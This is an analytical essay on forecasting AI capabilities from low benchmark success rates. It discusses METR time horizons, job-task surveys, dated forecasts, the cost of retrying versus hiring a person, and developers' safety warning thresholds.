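In early 2026, METR published a note on the limitations of its method, written by one of the original paper's main authors. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

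METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-constant curve, so it is not an independent measurement. If a model improves on long tasks that it rarely solves, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at any task.

METR also says it can't measure 99% horizons because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero. So nobody has tested the ratio of one seventieth, which comes entirely from Ord's assumption.

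Human completion times add more uncertainty to time horizons. When METR (2026) released its enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

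Modelling choices matter less for the 50% horizon. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the current pace, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in a little over a month.

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest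 models, the two methods gave nearly the same results. But there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take people about 30 hours.

### Four growth curves and the 80% horizon

In February 2026, Moss reanalysed METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian model that gives each task its own difficulty. Moss tried four assumptions about growth. In one, horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. In two others, quadratic and power-law growth, the doubling time can shrink. In the fourth, ability levels off.

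All four assumptions fitted the past data about equally well, but they gave different forecasts. The table shows when each predicted that horizons would reach one month of human work. Under the fourth assumption, horizons almost never reached that length.

| Growth | 50% horizon | 80%, task of average difficulty | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
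| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The last two columns differ because tasks of the same length can vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% success rate on a task of average difficulty. Its rate can rise by at most 20 points on a much easier task, but it can fall by up to 80 points on a much harder one. If the easier task multiplies the odds of success by 20 and the harder one divides them by 20, the rates are 99% and 17%, which average 58%. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

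Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons describe tasks of average difficulty, so they are about ten times too long for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 48 seconds for a random one.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the variation in difficulty already affects the curve's shape. Moss then accepted that METR's method does not describe an average task. METR's 80% horizon for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, between Moss's figures of 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one.

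A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model and agreed that the horizon for a random task is the right one to use. The statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's figures were low because they included tasks whose human completion times were only estimated. By one account, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. An error in a task's estimated length makes the task look unusually easy or hard for its length, which exaggerates the variation in difficulty.

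I think the tenfold correction is probably too large, since METR's method already includes some of the effect and errors in human times explain some of the rest. Even if it is right, it shifts forecasts by only about 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current pace. By comparison, the choice between quadratic and exponential growth in Moss's table moves the 80% date for a random task by 21 months.

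### Why the slope decides how abrupt progress is

How quickly a rare success becomes a common one depends on how fast horizons grow and how steeply success falls with task length. On a logistic curve, the slope is the fall in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in task length. A tenfold increase in the horizon raises the log-odds on any given task by the same amount. The slope is about 2.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.27 for the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

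The table shows how long a given rise in success takes on tasks of a fixed length. All three rows assume that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 1% to 50% | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord) | 10 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Logistic, slope 2.3 | 24 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| Logistic, slope 0.27 | 17 years | 8 years | 9 years |

With a steep slope, models go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at most of them within a year or two, while much longer tasks remain out of reach. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. With a shallow slope, success rises slowly on tasks of every length at once, which they call a rising tide. A 1% success rate could therefore be followed soon by a large change or by almost none, even if the doubling time is the same.

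A doubling time is also a poor measure of progress when success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's current figure. Yet success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

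### What happened on thousands of job tasks

Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the tasks for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 graded answers.

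The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know that the answers came from AI. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager would accept the answer without edits, though a 7 met only the minimum requirements. A 9 meant that the answer was better than an average worker's. On average, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9.

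Success rates varied little with task length. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models' estimated success rate was 67% on tasks that take people about six minutes and 44% on tasks that take five days. On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the rate rose from 60% to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

These models were far from dependable, even on short tasks. During the period, the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. METR's software tasks require agents to produce working results, yet METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on them.

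Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will be 88% to 97% in 2030, depending on task length. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. They expect near-perfect success at that standard around 2035.

They call these projections an upper bound, because limits on computation and slower improvements in algorithms could hold back future models. But the newest model in the survey is more than a year old, and progress on METR's tasks has sped up since then. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where they had few observations, although another formula gave similar results.

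A 90% success rate would still leave many mistakes in routine use. If a model had a 90% chance of success on every task, a worker who delegated five tasks to it would get all five done correctly only 59% of the time.

### Why the two slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data and got a slope of 1.08, four times the slope from their own data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope is steeper still, at 2.3, presumably because fitting one curve to many models of different ability makes it flatter than their separate curves. Mertens and colleagues checked whether this flattening explained the shallow slope in their own data, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one.

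METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, which nearly every recent model can do, while the survey has very few tasks that short. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered the slope only to 0.99.

The subject of the tasks doesn't explain the difference either. The survey's slope was 0.29 for computing and mathematical occupations, which are closest to METR's tasks. The steepest slope among the 22 occupational groups was 0.39, for personal care and service, and in about half the groups the slope was indistinguishable from zero.

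The kind of task probably matters more. Each task in the survey had to fit into about 150 words and include everything needed to answer it, and the models had to reply in at most 700 words. A report that takes a worker ten hours may require finding documents, asking colleagues and correcting early drafts. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt removes much of the chain of steps that makes the job long. METR's longer tasks keep that chain, since an agent has to run code, find errors and fix them. But some software tasks also lack a clear link between length and difficulty. According to METR's note on limitations, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them.

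Human grading could flatten the curve if some ratings are random, because random ratings pull every success rate towards 50%. However, about three quarters of the ratings would have to be random to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27 near the middle of the curve. That is implausible, because Mertens and colleagues excluded about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks and contradictory answers.

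Graders may also have missed more mistakes on long tasks, which would be a more serious problem. A worker can quickly see whether a short email is good enough, but an error in a ten-hour analysis may appear only when somebody uses it. The graders judged the final text and didn't have to act on it. Expert review can be stricter than automatic grading when the expert is responsible for the result. In METR's study of code that passed its tests, maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

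Workers estimated how long each task would take instead of doing it, and errors in those estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. That seems too large, but METR's experience with estimated times suggests that smaller errors are common and could explain part of the gap.

METR's steeper curve is probably the better guide for an agent that must complete long, connected work. The survey is closer to actual use when the task is a short written answer to a well-described problem. Neither covers much of the work that depends on other people or on knowledge of a particular workplace.

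### Horizons inside AI companies

Some companies have started measuring horizons on their own staff's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results using each model's score on a broader capabilities index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

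Naam discusses the objection that part of the gap could come from tasks nobody could complete. If 15% of requests inside a company are impossible, for example because they lack essential information, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's formula, that alone would make the 80% horizon nearly four times shorter.

How much a 33-fold gap matters also depends on the slope. Suppose the company's own horizon is 33 times shorter than the extrapolated 80% horizon. If the slope is 2.3, the model's real success rate on a task at the extrapolated horizon is about 11%, so it fails at most of the work that the benchmark suggests it can do. If the slope is 0.27, the rate is about 73%.

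## How have forecasts from low scores turned out?

All these methods can be checked against later models, but two kinds of forecast should be judged separately. In a controlled study, researchers train a family of models that differ mainly in scale and test whether the small models' scores predict the large models' scores. In a dated forecast, someone predicts what the best models will score by a given date, such as January 2026. By then, developers will have changed their training data, their methods and the tools around the model, as well as its size.

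### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

Controlled forecasts such as OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding score succeeded on tasks that the researchers had chosen. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead went through all 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. They checked whether each task's score improved along a simple curve:

y = a·exp(cx) + b

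Here y is the score, x measures the model's prediction error on a fixed set of text, and a, b and c are constants.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted the curve closely. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped around too much, showed no trend, fell as models improved, or followed an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part.

The 39% reflects how well the curve fitted the models. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether the small models predicted the large ones, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. Some tasks count as irregular even though their low early scores eventually rose. The worrying tasks for someone forecasting whether a low score will rise are those where scores fell or showed no trend.

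Some of the irregularity comes from the test setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both the earlier study and DataDecide, which trained small models on many collections of text. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was visible in the earlier study, which covered a wider range.

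The text used to measure loss can also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two different collections of text followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they measured loss on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another task, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. A forecaster who borrows a published curve therefore needs to check that it holds for their own models and tests.

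Averages over many tasks tend to be steadier. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite a study in which David Owen could predict models' overall performance on BIG-Bench from training compute, but not their performance on individual tasks.

### The same computation a few months later

A curve relating computation to scores could also go out of date as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with thousands of open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and treated it as what a developer could attain with good current methods. At 10^24 operations, the attainable score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and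 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would have scored at or below the curve. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. In the earliest comparison, too many newer models beat the curve on the hard MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

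A curve that was far too high would also meet the two-point margin, because all the newer models would score below it and 100% is only two points more than 98%. However, Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that depends on how far scores are from the curve, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks.

On those four, a forecaster who knew how much computation the next models would use could have predicted the best scores fairly well, but would have guessed too low on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also found that models without later training scored far below the attainable level on mathematics and instruction following, but close to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A low mathematics score from such a model is therefore a poor guide to the score its developer could get.

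The test was fairly easy in one respect, because it covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had already used. It shows that the curve loses accuracy slowly on some benchmarks as new models come out, but it doesn't show that the curve holds for much larger models.

### Five dated forecasts

Forecasts by calendar date have missed in both directions.

| What was forecast | Level at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
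|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agents, January 2026 | 33% | 54% | about 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents, January 2026 | 62% | 87% | about 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 64% | 85% | 75% |
| Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 5 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours by November |

MATH is a set of competition problems for school students. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned paid forecasters to predict the best score a year later. They expected slow progress at first and did not expect models to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

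Google had trained Minerva further on mathematical and scientific text, and took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt per problem, Minerva scored about 34%, so this voting explains part of the forecast's error, but that was still more than twice the forecast score. A forecast extrapolated from earlier models' scores could not have accounted for either change.

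Pimpale and colleagues made the first two SWE-bench forecasts in February 2025. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings to benchmark scores. In tests on past models, the method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing release date with training computation roughly doubled the error. Release date is probably the better guide because it also reflects improvements in methods and data.

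Some of those tests looked only two months ahead, so a larger error after a year isn't surprising. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast for the best agents. With a minimal agent that had only a command line, the same model scored about 74%, 20 points above the forecast for simple agents.

The two errors probably have different causes. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out models that reason at length before answering. Developers then trained models to do much of what elaborate agent software had done for them, and the gap between simple and elaborate agents shrank from 29 points to about seven. At the top end, the formula assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but faulty tests that reject correct code may keep the real maximum lower.

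The third SWE-bench forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. A commenter replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. Another commenter read the scenario's fastest curve as giving an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR estimated 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

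### A forecast and its early revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made the time horizon forecast in January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

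By then, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally and gave more weight to the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She thought that after ten more months of progress, models were unlikely to still fail at half of all day-long tasks.

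She also argued that long projects are easier to split up than short ones, since several people can usefully share a month-long project but not a small bug fix. Once models can dependably do tasks of about 80 hours, they might be able to divide much larger projects among themselves. Cotra doubted this would work fully. Her new guess for the end of the year was a horizon of over 100 hours.

So far, the original forecast looks better than the revision. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours, and six more weeks at the current pace would bring it to about 35. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, and Cotra was guessing about tasks like those in the old set.

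The count of 14 solved tasks may have contributed to the overshoot. A count of tasks that a model solves at least some of the time is closer to pass@k than to pass@1, while a time horizon depends on average success rates. Opus 4.6 had solved only four of the 19 tasks reliably.

### From near zero to nearly perfect

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. People could solve every game. MindStudio, a software company, reports that two later models scored about 7.8% and 30%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that OpenAI's model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

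The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other. A forecast for September could therefore have been very accurate or about 80 points off, depending on the harness, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

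ARC-AGI-3 gives little credit to a model that finishes a game using many more actions than people need, so the launch score also didn't mean that models finished one game in 200. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even once models could finish the games. Six months later, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize observes that the best models' results are now almost binary. Once a model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This resembles a task with one blocking step, so a low score can rise abruptly.

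Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose almost as fast. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% in January 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% in September. If that covers all 48 problems, Astra missed only one, so it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. Under the task scaling law with a slope of 0.3, going from 31% to 98% would take roughly 700,000 times as many parameters. No developer can scale a model that much in eight months, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than model size.

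Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, took longer. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. They thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. By then, the best scores were around 40% without tools and about 50% with them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because being able to search the web makes the exam easier.

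### Low scores on tasks that need judgement

A computer can check the answers to all the benchmarks in these forecasts, or at least compare them with a reference answer. This also makes the benchmarks easy to train for with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

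One such task is judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, they had researchers score proposals, discuss disagreements with a partner and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

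A model that picks at random gets 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points on 92 pairs. Fable 5's 60% is less than two standard errors above that. It is also the best of many scores, and if ten models all guessed independently, the highest score would average about 58%. The 60% may therefore reflect chance rather than partial success.

Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Astra is among the strongest models at work that can be checked, so general progress does not seem to have carried over to this task.

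The August results show some signs of ability. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions, more than three standard errors above chance. When both proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. They think future models could close the gap. But with so few pairs, an improvement from 60% to 65% would be impossible to distinguish from luck.

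METR (2026) found a similar contrast. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

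The zero is stronger evidence of a low success rate if METR's researchers read many designs. Ten useless designs would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. The researchers' ratings also show progress that a count of zero doesn't measure. METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

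We would expect ratings like these from models approaching a first success, but it is hard to predict the date of that success from a rise in ratings. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish. TASTE and METR's tasks are also less than a few years old, so the results so far show that progress has been slower than on mathematics, but not that there is a permanent limit.

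### Why famous benchmarks give no base rate

The benchmarks in this section can't show whether low scores usually rise quickly, since people hear about ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam partly because models improved on them so fast. A benchmark on which every model scores 4% for three years gets few announcements, and developers may stop running it.

Suppose models start at 5% on 100 benchmarks and reach 80% on 30 of them within two years. A forecaster who hears about 90% of those 30 but only 10% of the other 70 will know of 27 benchmarks where scores rose and seven where they did not. They would conclude that about four in five low scores rise, when the true share is three in ten.

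Developers add to the effect by training for benchmarks that attract attention. Scores on a famous benchmark may therefore rise faster than scores on an obscure one that was equally hard at the start, and faster than performance on the real work the benchmark represents.

Some benchmarks have low starting scores because of how their makers chose the questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues tested questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question, it will have scored zero on the questions that remain after this filtering, but it would average 30% on a second attempt. Part of an early rise on such a benchmark can therefore happen without any improvement in the models.

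A different kind of selection makes progress look slower than it is. Benchmark makers replace tests once models have nearly solved them, as ARC Prize has done with each generation of its puzzles. Someone who looks only at today's unsolved benchmarks will see many new ones and many that models have been slow to solve, but will miss the ones that models solved quickly.

To estimate a base rate, a researcher would have to choose the benchmarks before knowing how they turned out. They could take every benchmark published in 2024 on which the best model first scored between 1% and 10%, and follow all of them for the same length of time. They would need to run current models themselves on any benchmarks that developers had abandoned. They would also need to rerun older models with today's tools, so that a change of harness doesn't count as progress, and report tasks with checkable answers separately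 from tasks that need judgement.

Leaving out benchmarks that have not reached the threshold makes the wait seem shorter than it is. Suppose models reach 80% on four of ten benchmarks after 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and are still below 80% on the other six after two years. The average wait for the four is nine months, but the median wait for all ten is more than two years.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Scores quickly approached the maximum on a large fraction of them, but many others never came into wide use. Progress also came in bursts that were hard to foresee. The data predate today's models and include many benchmarks that were never especially hard, so they don't show how long models now take to get from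 their first successes to a nearly perfect score.

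## What success rate is high enough to matter?

Forecasters often use a 50% or 80% success rate as the threshold to predict, mostly for convenience. The success rate at which a model becomes useful depends on how bad a failure is and how easily someone can recognise a success.

### When retrying is cheaper than a human

Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and a person would charge H to do the task. A user who retries until an attempt passes the check needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the per-task success rate, and so pays (a + v)/p. This is less than H when

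p > (a + v)/H

If an attempt costs $3, a check costs $20 and a person charges $500, the break-even success rate is 23/500, or 4.6%. The same rate applies to a user who makes one attempt and hires the person if it fails, because they pay $23 for a chance of saving $500.

Checking accounts for most of the $23 in this example. If computation became free, the break-even rate would fall only to 4%, but if the check cost $1 instead of $20, it would fall to 0.8%. When checking costs as much as doing the work, the break-even rate is at least 100%, so no success rate is high enough. This can happen with a long analysis if the only way to find a mistake is to redo the reasoning.

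The formula assumes that the check is reliable. Reliability matters a lot at low success rates because false passes can outnumber real ones. If nobody can do the task at any price, H is the value of the result instead.

### When retries keep failing

On real tasks, each failure is evidence that this task is hard for the model. The user should therefore compare the break-even rate with the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given the failures so far.

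The table uses the same prices for three models, each with an average success rate of 10%. The first has a 10% chance on every task. The second has success rates that follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 2.7, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts. The third, the narrow model, always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In each case, the user stops retrying at the best moment and hires a person to do the tasks that remain unsolved.

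| Model | Attempts before giving up | Average cost per task | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate on every task | never gives up | $230 | $270 |
| Widely varying rates | 4 | $453 | $47 |
| Narrow | 1 | $473 | $27 |

For the model with widely varying rates, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after f failures is 0.3/(3 + f). It starts at 10% and falls to 7.5%, 6%, 5% and then 4.3%. The last figure is below the break-even rate, so the user should stop after four failures. A user who never gave up on the narrow model would keep paying for attempts forever on nine tasks out of ten.

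All three models have an average success rate more than twice the break-even rate, but two of them save less than 10% of the cost. So a low pass@1 can be enough to show that a model is worth trying, but not that it will save much money.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Even rare success is valuable in mathematics when a computer can check the proof. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000, OpenAI's upper limit for its earlier solutions. If checking is almost free and somebody would pay $100,000 for the proof, the break-even success rate is 2%. If an expert had to read each attempt, at a cost of another $3,000, the break-even rate would be 5%.

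Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but only once per problem rather than once per attempt. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 5.9% of the problems it attempted, which would be enough at either price. For this kind of work, a forecaster who waits for 50% success will notice the economic effect very late.

### Work that nobody checks

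If nobody checks the work, the user pays for every failure. Let D be the total cost of an undetected failure, including the cost of putting it right. Using the model then costs a + (1 − p)D on average, which is less than paying a person who never makes mistakes when

p > 1 − (H − a)/D

With the same $3 attempt and $500 person, the required success rate rises quickly with the cost of a mistake.

| Cost of an undetected failure | Success rate needed |
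|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 90% |
| $50,000 | 99% |
| $500,000 | 99.9% |

People make mistakes too. If the person fails 1% of the time and each failure costs the same, each of these rates falls by one percentage point.

If a reliable check costs $20 and a mistake costs $50,000, skipping the check saves money only if the model succeeds more than 99.96% of the time. A check this cheap is usually worth doing, so the table applies mainly to work that is expensive or impossible to check, such as irreversible actions by an agent. Since 99% success could come nearly two years after 50%, models may be profitable on checked work long before anyone should leave them unsupervised on work of the same length.

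### Misuse

Someone who wants to cause harm with a model may lose little from each failed attempt. If nobody notices the attempts, one success is enough. At a success rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts include at least one success 95% of the time.

Detection matters more here than the success rate. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the user permanently blocked. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

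p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, a user who keeps trying has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without detection, that user would almost certainly succeed eventually, and halving the success rate would only double the number of attempts needed on average.

The user also has to recognise the success. One correct answer among 99 wrong ones is little help to someone who can't tell which is correct and can't safely test them. A low success rate is therefore most worrying when failed attempts have few consequences for the user, other people don't notice them, and success is obvious.

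### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Some developers have set their warning levels far below reliable success. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) described a test of whether a model could act and spread without human help, with five example tasks that were each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks would trigger the warning.

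A model could meet this condition with an average score (pass@1) of only 6%, if it succeeded 10% of the time on three of the tasks and never on the other two. The main text of the policy calls the condition a "50% aggregate success rate", which a reader could easily mistake for a pass@1 of 50%.

Anthropic chose a 10% success rate because it expected developers could easily raise it much higher. This fits the policy's definition of a dangerous model, which includes any model that further training and better tools could make dangerous for less than 1% of the original training cost. Later reinforcement learning experiments support this expectation for tasks with checkable answers, but there is less evidence for tasks that need judgement.

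Ten tries are few, so chance affects whether the warning goes off. The table assumes five tasks with the same true success rate.

| True success rate on every task | Chance that the warning goes off |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

With ten tries at each of five tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% on every task would not trigger the warning almost a quarter of the time. More tries would make the result less random, but Anthropic allowed a budget of about $1,000 per try, so these 50 tries could already cost about $50,000.

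The policy also left a margin between the warning level and the danger level. Developers train models in separate steps, and serious tests take time, so a model could pass the danger level before anybody tested it. Anthropic measured these steps in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised a test after every fourfold increase and aimed to set the warning level a sixfold increase below the danger level. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test should then still be below the danger level at the next.

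Scale alone would rarely use up this margin. Under the task scaling law with a slope of 0.3, a sixfold increase in computation raises a 10% success rate only to about 17%, if parameters and data grow together. Better fine-tuning and tools can raise the rate much faster, and Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch such improvements.

### What happened when Anthropic applied the rule

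Anthropic used the one-in-ten rule in its model card for Claude 3, the report released with the model. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, so it did not trigger the warning. It made partial progress and passed an easier version of one task that didn't require registering a web address.

Anthropic sometimes stopped before ten tries because the model kept failing to make meaningful progress. This was a sensible use of partial credit, because so few failures alone would have been weak evidence.

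For cybersecurity, the model had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six categories, and experts had to find the successful attempts impressive. It scored 30% on one task, but the experts who read the attempts were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints and had started at the last difficult step. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some failures, and said its thresholds included extra margin for this.

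The policy think tank IAPS objected in *Responsible Scaling* that it is hard to translate a boundary such as "half the tasks at a 10% pass rate" into a level of risk to society. The objection is fair, because the rule was a guess about how soon a model might become dangerous and included no estimate of how likely or how large the harm would be.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024. It planned early-warning tests to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The first version aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Sixfold is a larger gap than Anthropic's fourfold one, so the warning has to come earlier to leave the same margin.

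### Early and late triggers

The time between a warning and the danger level depends on how fast success rates rise. The table assumes that the danger level is a 50% success rate, that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The last column shows how much warning time remains if the model reaches the trigger just after a test and the next test is three months later.

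| Success rate that triggers the warning | Time until 50% | Time left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 10% | 6.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 30% | 2.9 months | none |

A developer who needs six months to prepare safeguards would have to set the trigger near a 1% success rate, which takes hundreds of attempts to measure even roughly. Success rates also do not always rise this smoothly. On AISI's hardest cyber exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, so no trigger based on the success rate could have gone off between the two models.

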